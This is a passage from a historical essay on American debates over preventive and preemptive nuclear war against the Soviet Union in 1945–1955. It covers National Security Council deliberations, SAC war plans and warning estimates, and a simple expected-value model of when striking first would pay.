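Their chairman, Admiral Arthur Radford, spoke for them on 24 November, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1954) meeting. He said that once the Soviets reached a nuclear balance, the United States could no longer count on fear to keep them from starting a general war, and the Chiefs could no longer guarantee a US victory. He believed the Soviets would sooner or later force the issue, and he expected a showdown by 1959 or 1960 if Washington merely went on reacting to them. Until the Soviets had atomic plenty, he said, the Chiefs could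 guarantee a successful outcome to any war, limited or full-scale, that a firmer policy might bring.

Robert Cutler tried to state the disagreement fairly. The State Department opposed actions that would provoke war, he said, while Radford wanted to take greater risks of war "without, however, actually trying to provoke such a war". The distinction is real, since sending ships to break a blockade risks a war that one hopes to avoid, while sinking the other side's ships so that it will shoot back is a way of starting one. But Radford had just promised that the war would go well if it came before the Soviets caught up. A government that believes this has less reason to be careful about risking war, and may even be relieved if one of its risks leads to war.

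Eisenhower was impatient with the discussion. He agreed with Cutler's distinction but wanted to know "where and how" American policy was supposed to become more dynamic. He also objected to Radford's forecast, saying that if the American position was going to be as bad in 1960 as the Chiefs believed, the Russians would not need a nuclear attack to take over the United States.

Dulles agreed with the Chiefs that the coming Soviet atomic plenty was the one respect in which the American position was getting worse everywhere. But he argued that nothing the United States did around the edges of the Soviet Union would stop the Soviets from making bombs, and that Washington would have to act against Russia itself to do so. His most damaging question was whether the military really wanted, as he guessed, to tell Moscow to restore freedom to Czechoslovakia by a certain date "or else".

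When asked how the Chiefs would prevent a nuclear balance, Radford gave no direct answer. He said he could reply only "in a negative way" and described a conversation with a French general about North Africa. Dulles asked how the military would solve the problem there, and Radford said they would support the Arabs outright against the French. Dulles told him sharply that this was the State Department's business.

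The Chiefs had said that they could not name specific actions because these would also have to be diplomatic, economic and political. This was a reasonable position for military advisers, but it left them without a proposal. Any measure mild enough for the Council to accept would have left Soviet bomb production untouched, and stopping it by force would have meant war. Radford was unwilling to recommend war or to accept that the United States would lose its lead. The Council ended by discussing a study of what the United States might do before atomic plenty "at the risk of but without being provocative of war", a distinction Cutler had already drawn.

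### The draft of December 1954

The Planning Board, a committee of officials from the departments concerned, then drafted a new statement of basic policy, the National Security Council's NSC 5440 (1954), dated 13 December. The Board put disputed wording in brackets and named its proposers in footnotes, so the draft shows what the departments disputed and what they did not.

In paragraph 25, the Board conceded the central factual claim behind preventive war. It saw no prospect of stopping the growth of Soviet nuclear capabilities or reducing Soviet armed strength except by agreement with Moscow or by "large-scale military action". It added that for the United States to initiate such action for this purpose was "not an acceptable course either to the U.S. or its major allies". Elsewhere the Board judged Soviet leaders very unlikely to accept an effective system of arms control. It therefore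 rejected preventive war even though it expected the Soviet arsenal to keep growing.

Paragraph 35 set a general rule that the United States and its allies must "reject the concept of preventive war" and do nothing meant to provoke war. Without the second part, a government could have renounced preventive war and still tried to goad the Soviets into firing first.

Neither sentence is in brackets, so the Board recorded no objection to them from Defense or the Joint Chiefs, even though the Chiefs had an adviser on the Board. The disputes were about how hard to push Moscow short of war.

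| Paragraph | Disputed wording | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Keep the Soviet threat within acceptable proportions | State, Treasury, CIA, Bureau of the Budget |
| 23 | Ultimately diminish the threat to acceptable proportions | Defense, Joint Chiefs, and the foreign aid and mobilisation agencies |
| 25 | There is no prospect of significantly reducing other communist military strength either, without agreement or war | State, Treasury, CIA, Bureau of the Budget |
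| 29 | While deterring aggression, remain prepared to fight a general war forced on the United States | Defense, Joint Chiefs |
| 35 | Avoid actions regarded as provocative if they would cost the government public support for using force later | State |
| 47 | Use negotiation actively, without relaxing defences | State |
| 47 | Treat most negotiation as fruitless, and perhaps hazardous, until Moscow changes its basic attitude | Joint Chiefs |

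The bracket in paragraph 25 concerned the Chiefs' whole case. "Other" communist strength presumably meant mainly China's. If the United States could not reduce even that without a major war, a more dynamic policy had very few achievable aims, and the Chiefs' supporters had reason to leave the sentence out.

In paragraph 35, the State Department wanted the rule to cover what others might reasonably fear as well as what Americans intended. Its bracketed passage warned that if communist leaders decided the United States was "bent on aggressive war", they might feel forced to start one themselves at a time of their choosing. The Board as a whole accepted much of this reasoning in another paragraph, predicting that the risk of general war would probably not stop the Soviets from taking military action against Western moves they saw as an imminent threat. On this view, even loose talk of preventive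 war was dangerous because it could provoke the preemptive attack that its advocates feared.

The paragraph containing this rule also required the United States to oppose aggression despite the risk of general war, and to prevail if that war came. Under the preceding paragraph, the United States had to be ready to risk general war or the loss of its allies' support if the only alternative was to give in to aggression. A president could therefore accept enormous risks in defending Berlin, but he could not create a crisis on the grounds that a war would go better for the United States in 1955 than in 1960.

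The Board and the Chiefs differed most over what the Soviets would do once they could cripple the United States, which the Board expected them to be able to do within about five years. Radford thought they would force a showdown. The Board thought they would almost certainly not be tempted to start a general war unless they believed they could destroy or neutralise the American bombers first. It therefore wanted to protect the bombers, and expected the danger to come mostly from subversion and local aggression.

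Events after 1954 support the Board's view more than Radford's, though not completely. In November 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, fairly close to the kind of showdown Radford had predicted. But Khrushchev let the deadline pass, and no war followed.

### The Council's decision

The Council discussed the draft on 21 December. The Chiefs had circulated tentative comments the evening before, objecting to many parts of it. General Nathan Twining of the Air Force, who sat in for Radford, said he had nothing to add to the written comments.

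According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1954) meeting, Dulles said "of course we have ruled out preventive war" and then considered what the Chiefs might want instead. He had some sympathy for them, because he had called for a more dynamic policy himself in the 1952 campaign. He assumed that using the lead to change the Soviet system meant trying to overthrow the communist governments of China and Eastern Europe, and he expected the attempt to cause general war. Even if it somehow did not, and the United States split the communist bloc, he thought the Soviet Union would still have all its bombs and the Western alliance would almost certainly have broken up, because the allies would never go along.

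Another idea was to warn Moscow that taking any other free country, such as Finland or Vietnam, would mean war. Symington and Solarium's Task Force B had proposed similar warnings. Dulles conceded that this might work, but said that it too would leave Soviet atomic strength untouched and would be disastrous for allied unity. Eisenhower disliked the idea because, he said, telling an enemy where the line is invites him to take everything on his side of it.

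Dulles also questioned whether time was on Moscow's side. He expected nationalism to grow in Eastern Europe and China to become more independent, until no single man in the Kremlin could decide on sudden action for the whole bloc. China did break with the Soviet Union within a decade. In a preventive war in 1955, the United States would have fought both countries to escape the combined threat from an alliance that was about to break up.

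George Humphrey, who in 1953 had mentioned an American attack as a possibility to budget for, now said that preventive war was "obviously out", as was rolling back communism by force. He concluded that the United States should learn to coexist with the Soviet Union and withdraw from places it did not intend to defend, including Indochina. Eisenhower objected that if India fell, the Middle East would follow, and that Humphrey was in effect calling for a situation "which would necessitate resort to preventive war". Eisenhower was using the prospect of such a war to argue for keeping India out of communist hands, but the remark suggests that he could still imagine the United States having to fight one.

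His decisions about the armed forces suggested the opposite. On 9 December the Council had noted his order to reduce them from a Korean War peak of well over three million to 2.94 million by mid-1955 and 2.815 million by mid-1956. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1953-1954* (Watson 1998), the Chiefs' official history, calls these cuts drastic. They largely spared the bombers, but a president who expected to exploit the lead in a confrontation over Eastern Europe would have had good reason to keep his soldiers until it was over.

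The Council settled the dispute over negotiation by keeping only the first sentence of paragraph 47, which said that the United States should be ready to negotiate whenever its security interests would clearly benefit. The decision left out both the State Department's call for active diplomacy and the ban on talks that the Chiefs had wanted since June. Eisenhower pointed out that the West could not keep public support if it always said no.

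The Council amended and adopted a revised version on 5 January 1955, issued it the next day as NSC 5501, and Eisenhower approved it on 7 January. The Planning Board had drafted the paper to replace NSC 162/2 and override any conflicting security policy. NSC 5501 kept the rejection of preventive war and of acts intended to provoke war, which NSC 162/2 had not explicitly prohibited. An officer who proposed preventive war after Eisenhower approved the paper was therefore arguing against written presidential policy, unlike the Advance Study Group in the spring of 1954.

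The ban constrained Eisenhower's subordinates more than Eisenhower himself, since he could have changed it at any time with another policy paper. It applied only to wars that the United States chose to start, so the Air Force could still plan to strike first on warning of a Soviet attack.

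## From preventive war to preemptive attack

On 28 January 1954, almost a year before Eisenhower approved the formal ban on preventive war, General Curtis LeMay lectured and took questions for three hours at the National War College. LeMay had directed the B-29 raids on Japan in 1945 and had commanded SAC since 1948. A Marine colonel asked how well SAC could destroy Soviet atomic forces on the ground. According to the transcript, which LeMay's chief of staff returned to the college in March (Montgomery 1954), LeMay said the United States would have to decide "at some time or other" to launch its attacks. That could be as early as when American intelligence reported that the Soviets intended to drop a bomb on the United States, or as late as when one fell. He said he did not know which it would be and added, "I move when I am told."

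LeMay's answer covers both retaliation and preemption. NSC-68 had allowed preemption, and the ban did not forbid it. An attack based on a report of Soviet intentions could be preemptive or preventive, depending on how soon the Soviets meant to act.

### Airfields before factories

According to Njolstad, the first American plans for atomic war, in 1946 and 1947, called for SAC to bomb some twenty Soviet cities to paralyse the enemy's will. LeMay told the college that the usual rule was to win the air battle before attacking anything else. SAC could ignore this rule when he took over, because the Soviets had no atomic bomb to retaliate with.

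After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, planners gave SAC three tasks. Bravo, or blunting, meant destroying the Soviet atomic force on the ground. Romeo, or retardation, meant slowing the Soviet army's advance into Western Europe. Delta, the older task, meant destroying the industry that supported the Soviet war effort. The Joint Chiefs put Bravo first. Njolstad ranks Delta second, but SAC's director of operations, Major General A. J. Old, told visiting officers in March 1954 that Romeo came second.

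Most of the targets were still industrial. LeMay said that the bulk of them belonged to the Delta task and that nobody had yet designated the Romeo targets. But one 1954 SAC plan covered up to 1,700 aiming points, including 409 airfields, and LeMay foresaw bombing every airfield in the Soviet Union, about 600 by his estimate, in the first attack.

He also said that blunting was SAC's most difficult task. SAC knew where many Soviet airfields were but had no pictures of them, and it doubted that they would show up on a bomber's radar. To practise, crews made simulated attacks on a set of coordinates in a cornfield eight miles from Springfield, Missouri, using maps and photographs that were 17 years old. They aimed at something that showed up on radar, such as a railway yard, and a computer on the aircraft calculated where to release the bomb to hit the cornfield. Half the simulated bombs fell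 within 2,600 feet of the target, close enough for an atomic bomb to wreck any aircraft still parked there.

LeMay accepted that his bombers could not stop Soviet aircraft that had already taken off, though they could destroy the bases those aircraft would need for another mission. A list of Soviet airfields therefore does not prove that SAC planned to strike first, because SAC would have wanted the same list for retaliation. But the Bravo task would have worked far better if the Americans struck first, because an empty airfield was a much less valuable target.

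### "A smoking, radiating ruin"

On 15 March 1954, about thirty officers from all the services went to SAC's headquarters near Omaha for a briefing by Old. Three days later one of them, Captain W. B. Moore of the Navy, wrote it up in a memorandum, *Briefing given to the representatives of all services at SAC Headquarters* (U.S. Navy, 1954). The memorandum, which the historian David Alan Rosenberg published in *International Security* in the winter of 1981–82, is one of the best-known documents on American war planning.

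Old said that SAC had several hundred strike plans. The number of bombs it could drop depended mainly on where its tankers and bombers were when the order came.

| Where the aircraft started | Bombs dropped on the Soviet Union |
|---|---|
| Heavy bombers in the United States, refuelling on the way | About 200 |
| Tankers already overseas, all bombers in the United States | About 400 |
| Tankers and bombers both already overseas | 600–750 |

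SAC called the last case the optimum plan. The bombers would cross the Soviet radar line from many directions at once and bomb industrial targets and air bases as they reached them. Old showed a series of maps at half-hour intervals, with a line for each wing and a star for each group of bombs. Moore wrote that virtually all of Russia would be "a smoking, radiating ruin at the end of two hours".

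Moore reached a generous total of 735 bombers by adding 150 B-36s to 585 B-47s. Seven weeks earlier, LeMay had told the War College that SAC had 351 B-47s, and many of its other medium bombers were still propeller-driven B-29s and B-50s. LeMay had shown similar maps in that lecture and explained that the distances assumed jet speeds. The B-47 cruised at 425 knots but the B-36 at only about 305, so the real attack would probably have taken longer than two hours.

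The two hours also began only when the first bombers reached Soviet radar. Before that, SAC had to move its force abroad. LeMay said the first squadrons would leave between 12 and 24 hours after the Joint Chiefs gave the order, and that the optimum plan assumed "world conditions" in which the United States could mass its whole force. It was therefore poorly suited to preemption. If the Americans learned on Monday morning that the Soviets would attack on Monday night, SAC would have to use whatever forces were within reach. It could be sure of attacking with its whole force in place only if the president chose the date well in advance, as he would in a preventive war.

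An audience member asked how SAC's plans fitted the national policy of never striking the first blow. LeMay replied that the policy sounded very fine but was not in keeping with American history, and asked the officers to remember who had started the Revolutionary War, the War of 1812 and the Spanish-American War. He was "not advocating a preventive war", he said, but he believed that the United States would not hesitate to strike first if somebody pushed it far enough into a corner. Francis Matthews had been publicly rebuked for a similar appeal to the Revolution in 1950, but LeMay was speaking in secret and kept his command.

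He did not say what being in a corner meant. Moore noticed that nobody at the briefing raised the morality or the long-term effects of such an attack.

A policy that Dulles announced in early 1954 gave SAC another way to attack the Soviet Union first without breaking the rule against preventive war. The United States would depend mainly on its ability to retaliate "by means and at places of our own choosing". Njolstad takes this to include an atomic attack on the Soviet Union or China in response to even a small local war. LeMay read the policy the same way. When an army colonel asked about SAC's role in small wars, LeMay answered that he had understood there weren't going to be any.

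### The rising value of the first blow

The strategist Bernard Brodie had set out the basic logic in a 1946 essay, since reprinted by Air Force Magazine. Robert Oppenheimer had called the atomic bomb a weapon for aggressors, and Brodie replied that this was true only if the aggressor did not have to fear retaliation. Otherwise, Brodie wrote, destroying the enemy's cities a few hours or even days before the aggressor lost its own "may avail it little".

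A first strike is worth much more if it destroys the bombers that would retaliate. In 1949 the Soviets had almost no atomic bombs for SAC to destroy on the ground. By 1954 they had perhaps 150, still concentrated at airfields that American crews could reach. A first strike could now prevent a great deal of damage, but starting an unnecessary war had also become more dangerous, because some of the Soviet bombs would survive.

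A hypothetical example shows how these two facts fit together. Suppose the Soviets can send 150 bombs, and half would get through and destroy one American city each. If the Americans wait and the Soviets attack, 75 cities are destroyed. If the Americans strike first and destroy four fifths of the Soviet force, 30 bombs are left and 15 cities are destroyed. A president who is certain that the attack is coming will therefore save 60 cities by striking first. If no attack was coming, he will have needlessly lost 15 cities, killed millions of Soviet citizens and exposed Western Europe to invasion. Eisenhower could thus reject a war of choice as unthinkable and still want his bombers to move first if war was certain.

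The same figures also show why preemption is dangerous. When one side's forces are vulnerable, the other has a reason to strike on weak evidence. Counting only American cities, striking first looks better whenever the chance of a Soviet attack is above 20 per cent, since a one-in-five chance of losing 75 cities is as bad as the certain loss of 15. If the Soviets protected their bombers well enough that an American strike could destroy only a fifth of them, the United States would still lose 60 cities, and striking first would look better only if the chance of a Soviet attack were above 80 per cent.

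Doubts about American air defence made waiting look even worse. In July 1953, SAC tested the defences in an exercise called Tailwind. Shortly before it began, SAC secretly flew its bombers out of the country, some of them at low level over Mexico without asking permission. They returned to make mock attacks on cities on both coasts and inland. By SAC's account, the defenders intercepted two of the 99 bomber sorties before the bombs fell and made four more interceptions afterwards, which together counted as one and a half kills. Moore wanted to hear the Air Defense Command's account, and the defenders did better in a later drill. But LeMay concluded that the best way to stop a Soviet attack was to destroy the aircraft before they took off.

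He probably overestimated the danger of waiting, because the Tu-4, the bomber he knew the Soviets had in large numbers, was a copy of the short-ranged B-29.

### What would count as warning

LeMay called American intelligence "pretty sorry" at answering the questions that mattered most to SAC. He expected it to improve, but he thought it would never be good enough to tell him that a certain number of aircraft would leave a certain field at a certain time to attack the United States. Evidence that specific would prove an attack was imminent. Anything less, such as bombers gathering in the Arctic or sudden Soviet radio silence, could also mean an exercise or a precaution against an American attack.

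SAC's own preparations were just as ambiguous. To carry out the optimum plan, SAC would have had to send hundreds of bombers and tankers to Britain, Morocco and other bases within reach of the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders who noticed this would have had good reason to think an attack was coming, and their own bombers were vulnerable too. *Historical Trends on Preemption* compares such a crisis to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which each of two players has a reason not to cooperate, even though both would do better if they did.

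The warning time mattered because it determined how many American bombers would survive. Old showed the officers estimates of what a Soviet attack with 25 to 75 atomic weapons on SAC and its bases would do to SAC. The estimates varied with Soviet accuracy, duds and losses to the defences. The percentages in Moore's notes appear to be the share of SAC that the Soviets would destroy.

| Assumptions about the attack | No warning | 2 hours | 6 hours | 36 hours |
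|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable to the Soviets | 90% | 35% | 15% | 5% |
| Average | 69% | 23% | 10% | 3.4% |
| Least favourable to the Soviets | 8.9% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Under average assumptions, two hours of warning would cut the losses by two thirds. SAC would use the time to get its aircraft off the ground. LeMay said that in surprise drills at night and over weekends, half the force could leave within two hours and 80 to 90 per cent within five or six. The aircraft would circle at assigned points until the attack was over, then return to their bases or land elsewhere.

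Dispersal gave the president an alternative to preemption. Unlike an atomic attack, it could be reversed if the warning was false, because the bombers could come back. This is the strongest practical argument against striking on doubtful evidence, and it came from SAC's own plans. It failed only if the warning was very short, but LeMay thought that unlikely and said he could not visualise a complete surprise. If the Soviets crossed the American radar line everywhere at once, their bombers would take hours to reach the inland bases. If they tried to hit every base at once, some of their bombers would have to fly over the United States for a long time first.

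Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, were less confident. In the mid-1950s they examined many possible Soviet attacks and found that sensibly planned ones could prevent a sizeable American retaliation, even if the Soviets were weaker than Air Force intelligence estimated. *RM 868* (1952) had already called the protection of SAC "of central importance", because no air defence could stop every bomber. SAC's own table partly supports the analysts, since it shows SAC losing nine tenths of its force in the worst case with no warning. LeMay's confidence therefore depended on having at least a couple of hours' warning.

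The overseas bases shortened the flight, so SAC could drop more bombs sooner, but they were also closer to Soviet airfields, and LeMay admitted that they were more vulnerable. He had a plan to use only tankers abroad if politics prevented him from launching atomic bombers from allied soil. He told the officers in March that SAC's ultimate goal was to do without overseas bases altogether.

The bombs also took time to move. In May 1953 SAC and other commands held an exercise called Prophecy, which rehearsed an atomic strike in support of the army in Europe. The organisers allowed two hours for a simulated presidential decision. The order took almost eight hours to reach the agency that would release the weapons, and transport aircraft then needed nearly 24 hours to fly them to bombers waiting in England. LeMay said faster aircraft could shorten this. But with such delays, a president who wanted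 to preempt from British bases had to decide more than a day before the Soviets attacked, when there would be less evidence that an attack was coming.

### Who would decide

Eisenhower would have had to judge the evidence himself. LeMay insisted that he worked for the Joint Chiefs, and complained that one of them had recently feared he would start "dropping bombs" on his own wherever he pleased. But he had a good deal of freedom in how to carry out an order. Old said that only LeMay knew exactly how SAC would fight, and that LeMay would decide at the time. Old added that SAC did not worry about how many bombs the Joint Chiefs had allotted to it, because it would get them "when the bell rings".

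A new statement of basic policy, NSC 5602/1, put the rule in writing in March 1956. It reserved the use of nuclear weapons to the president but allowed him to authorise their use in advance. In his notes for The President and the Bomb, the historian Alex Wellerstein takes this as a hint that Eisenhower might let commanders act without asking him first. Advance authority makes sense if the president might die in a surprise attack. Letting a commander decide that an attack was about to happen would have been much more dangerous, and the policy's paragraph on nuclear weapons doesn't give commanders that power.

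Under the same policy, the president was to consult the appropriate allies before using nuclear weapons if there was time and nobody was attacking the United States or its forces. A preemptive strike would usually come before any such attack, but there would hardly ever be time to consult. The British might therefore have had little or no warning of an American attack launched from their own airfields.

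### The Killian panel

In 1954 Eisenhower asked his science advisers to study the technology of national defence. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a panel of more than forty scientists, who finished their report in February 1955. According to the minutes of the 17 March meeting (National Security Council, 1955), they told Eisenhower that the United States was close to the maximum explosive power it could get from nuclear weapons and that the Soviets were not.

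Eisenhower asked whether this was a good time to stop testing large weapons, since the United States was so far ahead, and suggested a limit of 100 kilotons. He was looking for a peaceful way to preserve the lead, and a moratorium might have preserved it without a war or a threat. James Fisk, Killian's deputy, objected that the United States still needed tests to develop weapons for different military uses, and another member pointed out that the Soviets might not keep to the limit. Neither Eisenhower nor his scientists were convinced that a moratorium would work.

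The panel expected the balance to depend increasingly on whether each side's forces could survive an attack. Lee DuBridge, one of its members, told the Council that SAC should eventually operate from the United States, once it had enough long-range bombers, though he did not want to give up the existing foreign bases. Bombers in Texas would have more warning than bombers in England, and a president who expected them to survive would have less reason to attack because of a rumour.

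The panel also asked the government to recognise the intercontinental ballistic missile as a programme "of highest priority", in a passage quoted by the Air Force Historical Foundation. These missiles would eventually make the warning problem worse. They cross the distance between the two countries in about half an hour, so LeMay would lose the five or six hours he wanted for dispersing his bombers. They would also make preemption harder, because they can be ready to fire at almost any time and give fewer signs of preparation than a fleet of bombers.

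Killian's panel also recommended better intelligence, but more reports would not help if some were false. According to the CIA's *Central Intelligence Agency Comments on the Report of the Technological Capabilities Panel*, the panel called for a broader examination of intelligence data, or a new technique, "for the discovery of hoaxes". A hoax could hide a real attack or suggest one that nobody had planned, and in a crisis a false warning might be enough to start a war.

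### When preemption turns into prevention

In *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959), Brodie called an attack preemptive rather than preventive only if the enemy had already decided to strike and had begun to act on that decision. The distinction is clear in theory but would be hard for a president to apply, because Moscow would make its decision in secret.

The vaguer the warning a planner accepts as grounds for striking first, the closer he comes to preventive war. In February 1947 the Joint Chiefs wrote, in a memorandum on industrial mobilisation that Gentile quotes, that the United States had to "recognize early that a war is practically at hand" if there was too little warning to mobilise. They also wanted it to recognise that early entry would bring important military advantages. But an advantage from going first is not evidence that the enemy is about to attack, and a planner who treats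 it as evidence will conclude that war is imminent whenever the military balance favours him.

The same slide can happen with the probabilities in the earlier example. The 20 per cent applied to an imminent attack. The chance of a Soviet attack in any given week was tiny, even in 1954, but people like Radford thought the chance of a showdown within five or six years was very high. Someone who uses the long-term figure to justify striking this week is proposing a preventive war, even if he calls it preemption.

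A supporter of preemption could fairly answer that a president who waits for perfect evidence will not have it until a bomb explodes. The alternative was to disperse the bombers and protect them better, as the RAND analysts wanted, so that waiting would be less dangerous. Strategic Air Command (SAC) did both to some extent, but it still planned to attack airfields. Its *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956) has a separate list of airfields with the weapons assigned to each. *Hope Springs Eternal* (Milne 2017) finds that neither superpower ever accepted permanent vulnerability to the other, and that both kept looking for a way to escape it.

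Officials did not always distinguish the two terms either. *Some Elements of a National Military Strategy*, a draft paper by an unnamed author that probably dates from 1958 and was published by the State Department, said that the United States would consider "launching a preventive war" only when convinced that an all-out Soviet attack was imminent. That is preemption by Brodie's definition and by the one most writers use now. The paper treated general war as useful only as a last resort against Soviet domination, so it was not reviving the ideas of Anderson or the Advance Study Group.

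Scholars have used the two terms just as loosely. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, the historian Alfred Vagts called almost every such case preventive war in a 1956 book, while Richard Tuck later called the same cases preemption. Gentile defines preventive war as striking an enemy that "appeared to threaten" an air attack, which covers both. Some of the officers he counts as supporters of preventive war may therefore have wanted only what LeMay wanted in 1954, which was to strike first once warned that a Soviet attack was coming.

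## Why both presidents refused

The idea of using the American lead before it shrank took eight main forms between 1945 and 1955. The ratios in the table compare American warheads with estimated Soviet ones.

| Date | Advocate | Proposal | American lead | Who refused | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1948 | Bertrand Russell | Atomic ultimatum: accept international control or face war | Monopoly, with 50 bombs by mid-1948 | Truman never took it up | None |
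| Summer 1948 | Churchill, in private | A showdown with Moscow | Monopoly | Truman, who chose the Berlin airlift | An airlift was less risky than forcing the roads |
| April 1950 | Unnamed Americans whom NSC-68 answered | Preventive war in the near future | About 300 to 3 | Nitze and his drafters | Moscow would not surrender, Western Europe would fall, and the war would be "morally corrosive" |
| August 1950 | Matthews and Anderson | War to "compel cooperation"; a week of atomic bombing | About 300 to 3 | Truman and Vandenberg | Preventive war is a weapon of dictators |
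| January 1951 | Symington | Attack China and threaten Moscow with atomic war if it committed aggression | 74 to 1 | Truman | No formal answer; his notes deny that the West was losing |
| September 1953 | Eisenhower | Consider a duty to start a war if the arms race became unbearable | 12 to 1 | Eisenhower, by choosing a cheaper deterrent | None |
| Spring 1954 | Advance Study Group | Deliberately bring on a war | 14 to 1 | Ridgway, then Eisenhower | American principles; the victor would inherit ruins |
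| June–December 1954 | Radford and the Joint Chiefs | Press Moscow harder and accept more risk of war | 14 to 1 | Dulles and Eisenhower | It would break the alliance and leave the Soviet bombs in place |

LeMay's wish to strike first on warning of a Soviet attack is not included here because neither president refused it. Most of the advocates asked for a threat, a warning or a bolder policy. As far as the record shows, neither president ever refused an attack order that was ready to sign.

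### Reasons that weakened

A shortage of bombs was a good reason for caution in 1948. By March 1954, SAC's briefers were describing a plan to drop 600 to 750 bombs on the Soviet Union, so a shortage cannot explain why Eisenhower refused that year.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* questions the explanation even for the early years, noting that Truman's government could have paid for faster bomb production, as it did after the Berlin crisis. It also argues that if Western governments weakened their armies by disbanding troops because they trusted the American monopoly to hold back Soviet tanks, they had more reason to keep that monopoly. These objections suggest that Truman was not preparing for a preventive war, but they do not show that he could have fought one in the summer of 1948 with the bombs and divisions he had then.

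Forecasts that put the Soviet bomb too far in the future may explain why few officials hurried. The United States also tried to buy up the world's known uranium, hoping other countries would find too little to build bombs, but the Soviets found enough on their own territory and in Czechoslovakia. *Historical Trends on Preemption* still finds it odd that so few people in the Truman administration discussed prevention, since governments in 2008 were already debating what to do about an Iranian bomb that might be years away. The mistaken forecasts can't explain the refusals after 1949, when the Soviets tested a bomb, and both presidents refused preventive war after that date.

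Some writers say that everyone after 1945 knew bombing could not make a country surrender, but the study cites Japan's surrender and Stalin's private fear of the American bomb, which he pretended not to feel. Stalin's fear is poor evidence that he would have given in to an ultimatum, because it led him to tell his scientists and spies to spare no effort in getting a bomb.

### Reasons that lasted or grew

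Western Europe was exposed to Soviet attack in all eight cases. In 1948 the danger came from the Soviet army. By 1954 more Western divisions stood in its way, but Soviet aircraft could now drop atomic bombs on London and Paris.

Allied opposition grew over time. In the 1940s the two best-known foreign advocates of a showdown were British, although neither held office. By December 1950 the British government was urging restraint in Korea. Longer-range bombers then made allied consent less necessary for an attack, but they did not remove the danger Dulles warned of in December 1954, that the alliance would break up.

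The alliance mattered so much partly because Washington wanted to leave Europe. *Stuck Onshore* finds that successive administrations hoped to build up France and West Germany until they could hold off the Soviets alone, so that American troops could go home. Eisenhower complained that the United States had ended up with "a greater position of responsibility than was necessary". A preventive war might have wrecked the countries that were supposed to take over, and would have left Americans to police a far larger area.

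The lack of any plan for governing a defeated Soviet Union became a stronger objection as American power grew. NSC-68 had called it doubtful that bombing would make Moscow surrender, whereas Eisenhower doubted in 1954 that it would leave anything to govern. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study of preventive and preemptive attack for the US Air Force, finds that large preventive attacks often fail to settle the conflict unless the attacker is willing to conquer, occupy and remake the other country. Destroying the bomb plants but leaving the Soviet government in place would probably have delayed the program by only a few years. The Soviets would then have rebuilt the plants in better-hidden places, and the next president would have faced the same decision.

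Moral objections to preventive war appear in NSC-68, Truman's address and Ridgway's protest. They are much less prominent in the Council's debates of late 1954, where Dulles argued mainly about allies and Soviet bombs. Eisenhower's memorandum of September 1953 even used moral language that favored preventive war.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* ranks moral aversion first among the causes of restraint. It says that to fight a preventive war with public support, Truman would have had to arrange events so that the Soviets looked like the aggressors. It suggests that Roosevelt may have been doing this in the Atlantic in 1941, when the US Navy operated against German submarines before the two countries were at war. Truman had no comparable opening until North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and by then the Soviets had the bomb. On this account, he lost the opportunity during the US nuclear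 monopoly because of the norm, whether or not he shared it. But he still kept the war inside Korea after the invasion gave him a communist aggressor to point to.

Habit may have mattered as much as principle. Francis Gavin, in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, points out that until 1950 the United States disarmed almost completely in peacetime. It expected to be attacked first and then mobilise slowly for a war of attrition. A government organised this way was badly placed to start a war, whatever its leaders thought of the morality.

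The Soviet Union also held back when it had a reason to strike early. West Germany joined NATO in May 1955 without the Soviet attack the allies had feared. Stalin and his successors had no democratic scruples about starting wars, so their restraint suggests that fear of the consequences can be enough to stop a state from striking early. But they had more to fear because they were much weaker in nuclear weapons.

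Over time, it also became easier to believe that a build-up would work. Truman was still holding down the military budget when he refused to exploit the lead in 1948, so that refusal did not depend on this belief. After 1950 he could see the new forces arriving. RAND's observation about the United States after 2001 also applies here. The power that lets a state attack first also lets it handle most threats by deterrence or defence, so it has less need to attack.

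Both presidents usually doubted that a general war was inevitable, but both wavered. In December 1950 Truman thought one might have begun, but the United States was badly prepared for it, which gave him another strong reason for caution. Eisenhower wavered in 1953, when American forces were far stronger.

### When striking first would pay

RAND reduces the decision to two things, how much better it is to attack than to be attacked later and how certain the later attack is. It counts the American response to the first Soviet bombs as a fairly easy case, because the threat was uncertain and an attack looked only marginally better than the alternative. A leader who cares about the expected result should strike now if

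p1·V − c1 > q(p2·V − c2) + (1 − q)S

V is the value of winning and S is the value of continued peace. The chances of winning a war now or later are p1 and p2, and the losses from the two wars are c1 and c2. The chance that war will come anyway is q.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 100, S is 40, p1 is 0.6, c1 is 70, p2 is 0.4 and c2 is 150. War now is worth 60 − 70, or −10. War later is worth 40 − 150, or −110. Waiting brings −110 with probability q and 40 otherwise, which averages 40 − 150q. War now is better only if that average is below −10, which requires q to be greater than one third.

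More generally, let W1 be the value of war now and W2 the value of war later. As long as peace is better than the later war, striking is better than waiting if q is greater than (S − W1) ÷ (S − W2). S − W1 is what the leader gives up by choosing war now instead of peace, and S − W2 is what he loses if he waits and war comes anyway.

| Change to the example | Strike only if the chance of a later war exceeds |
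|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Losing Western Europe raises c1 to 100 | 53% |
| Ruins make victory worth half as much (V = 50) | 47% |
| A build-up improves the later war (p2 = 0.5, c2 = 120) | 45% |
| Hydrogen bombs double the cost of the later war (c2 = 300) | 17% |
| Stronger forces improve the early war (p1 = 0.8, c1 = 60) | 13% |

The hostage argument can therefore change a president's decision. In the original example, a president who put the chance of a later war at 40 per cent would attack, but he would not if he expected to lose Western Europe.

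The last two rows show why the argument revived in 1954. If hydrogen bombs make the later war twice as damaging and stronger American forces improve the outcome of the early one, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. Radford expected a showdown by 1959 or 1960, so his estimate was surely above that. Dulles and Eisenhower could still refuse by judging the early war more damaging, victory less valuable or the chance of a later war close to zero, and in one way or another they did all three.

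The formula can also explain why Russell changed his mind. After 1949 he came to favour Western concessions to Moscow, and people have called him a hypocrite for it. *Historical Trends on Preemption* suggests that he may have been consistent. Japan could not retaliate in 1945, but the Soviet Union would soon be able to, so c1 had risen.

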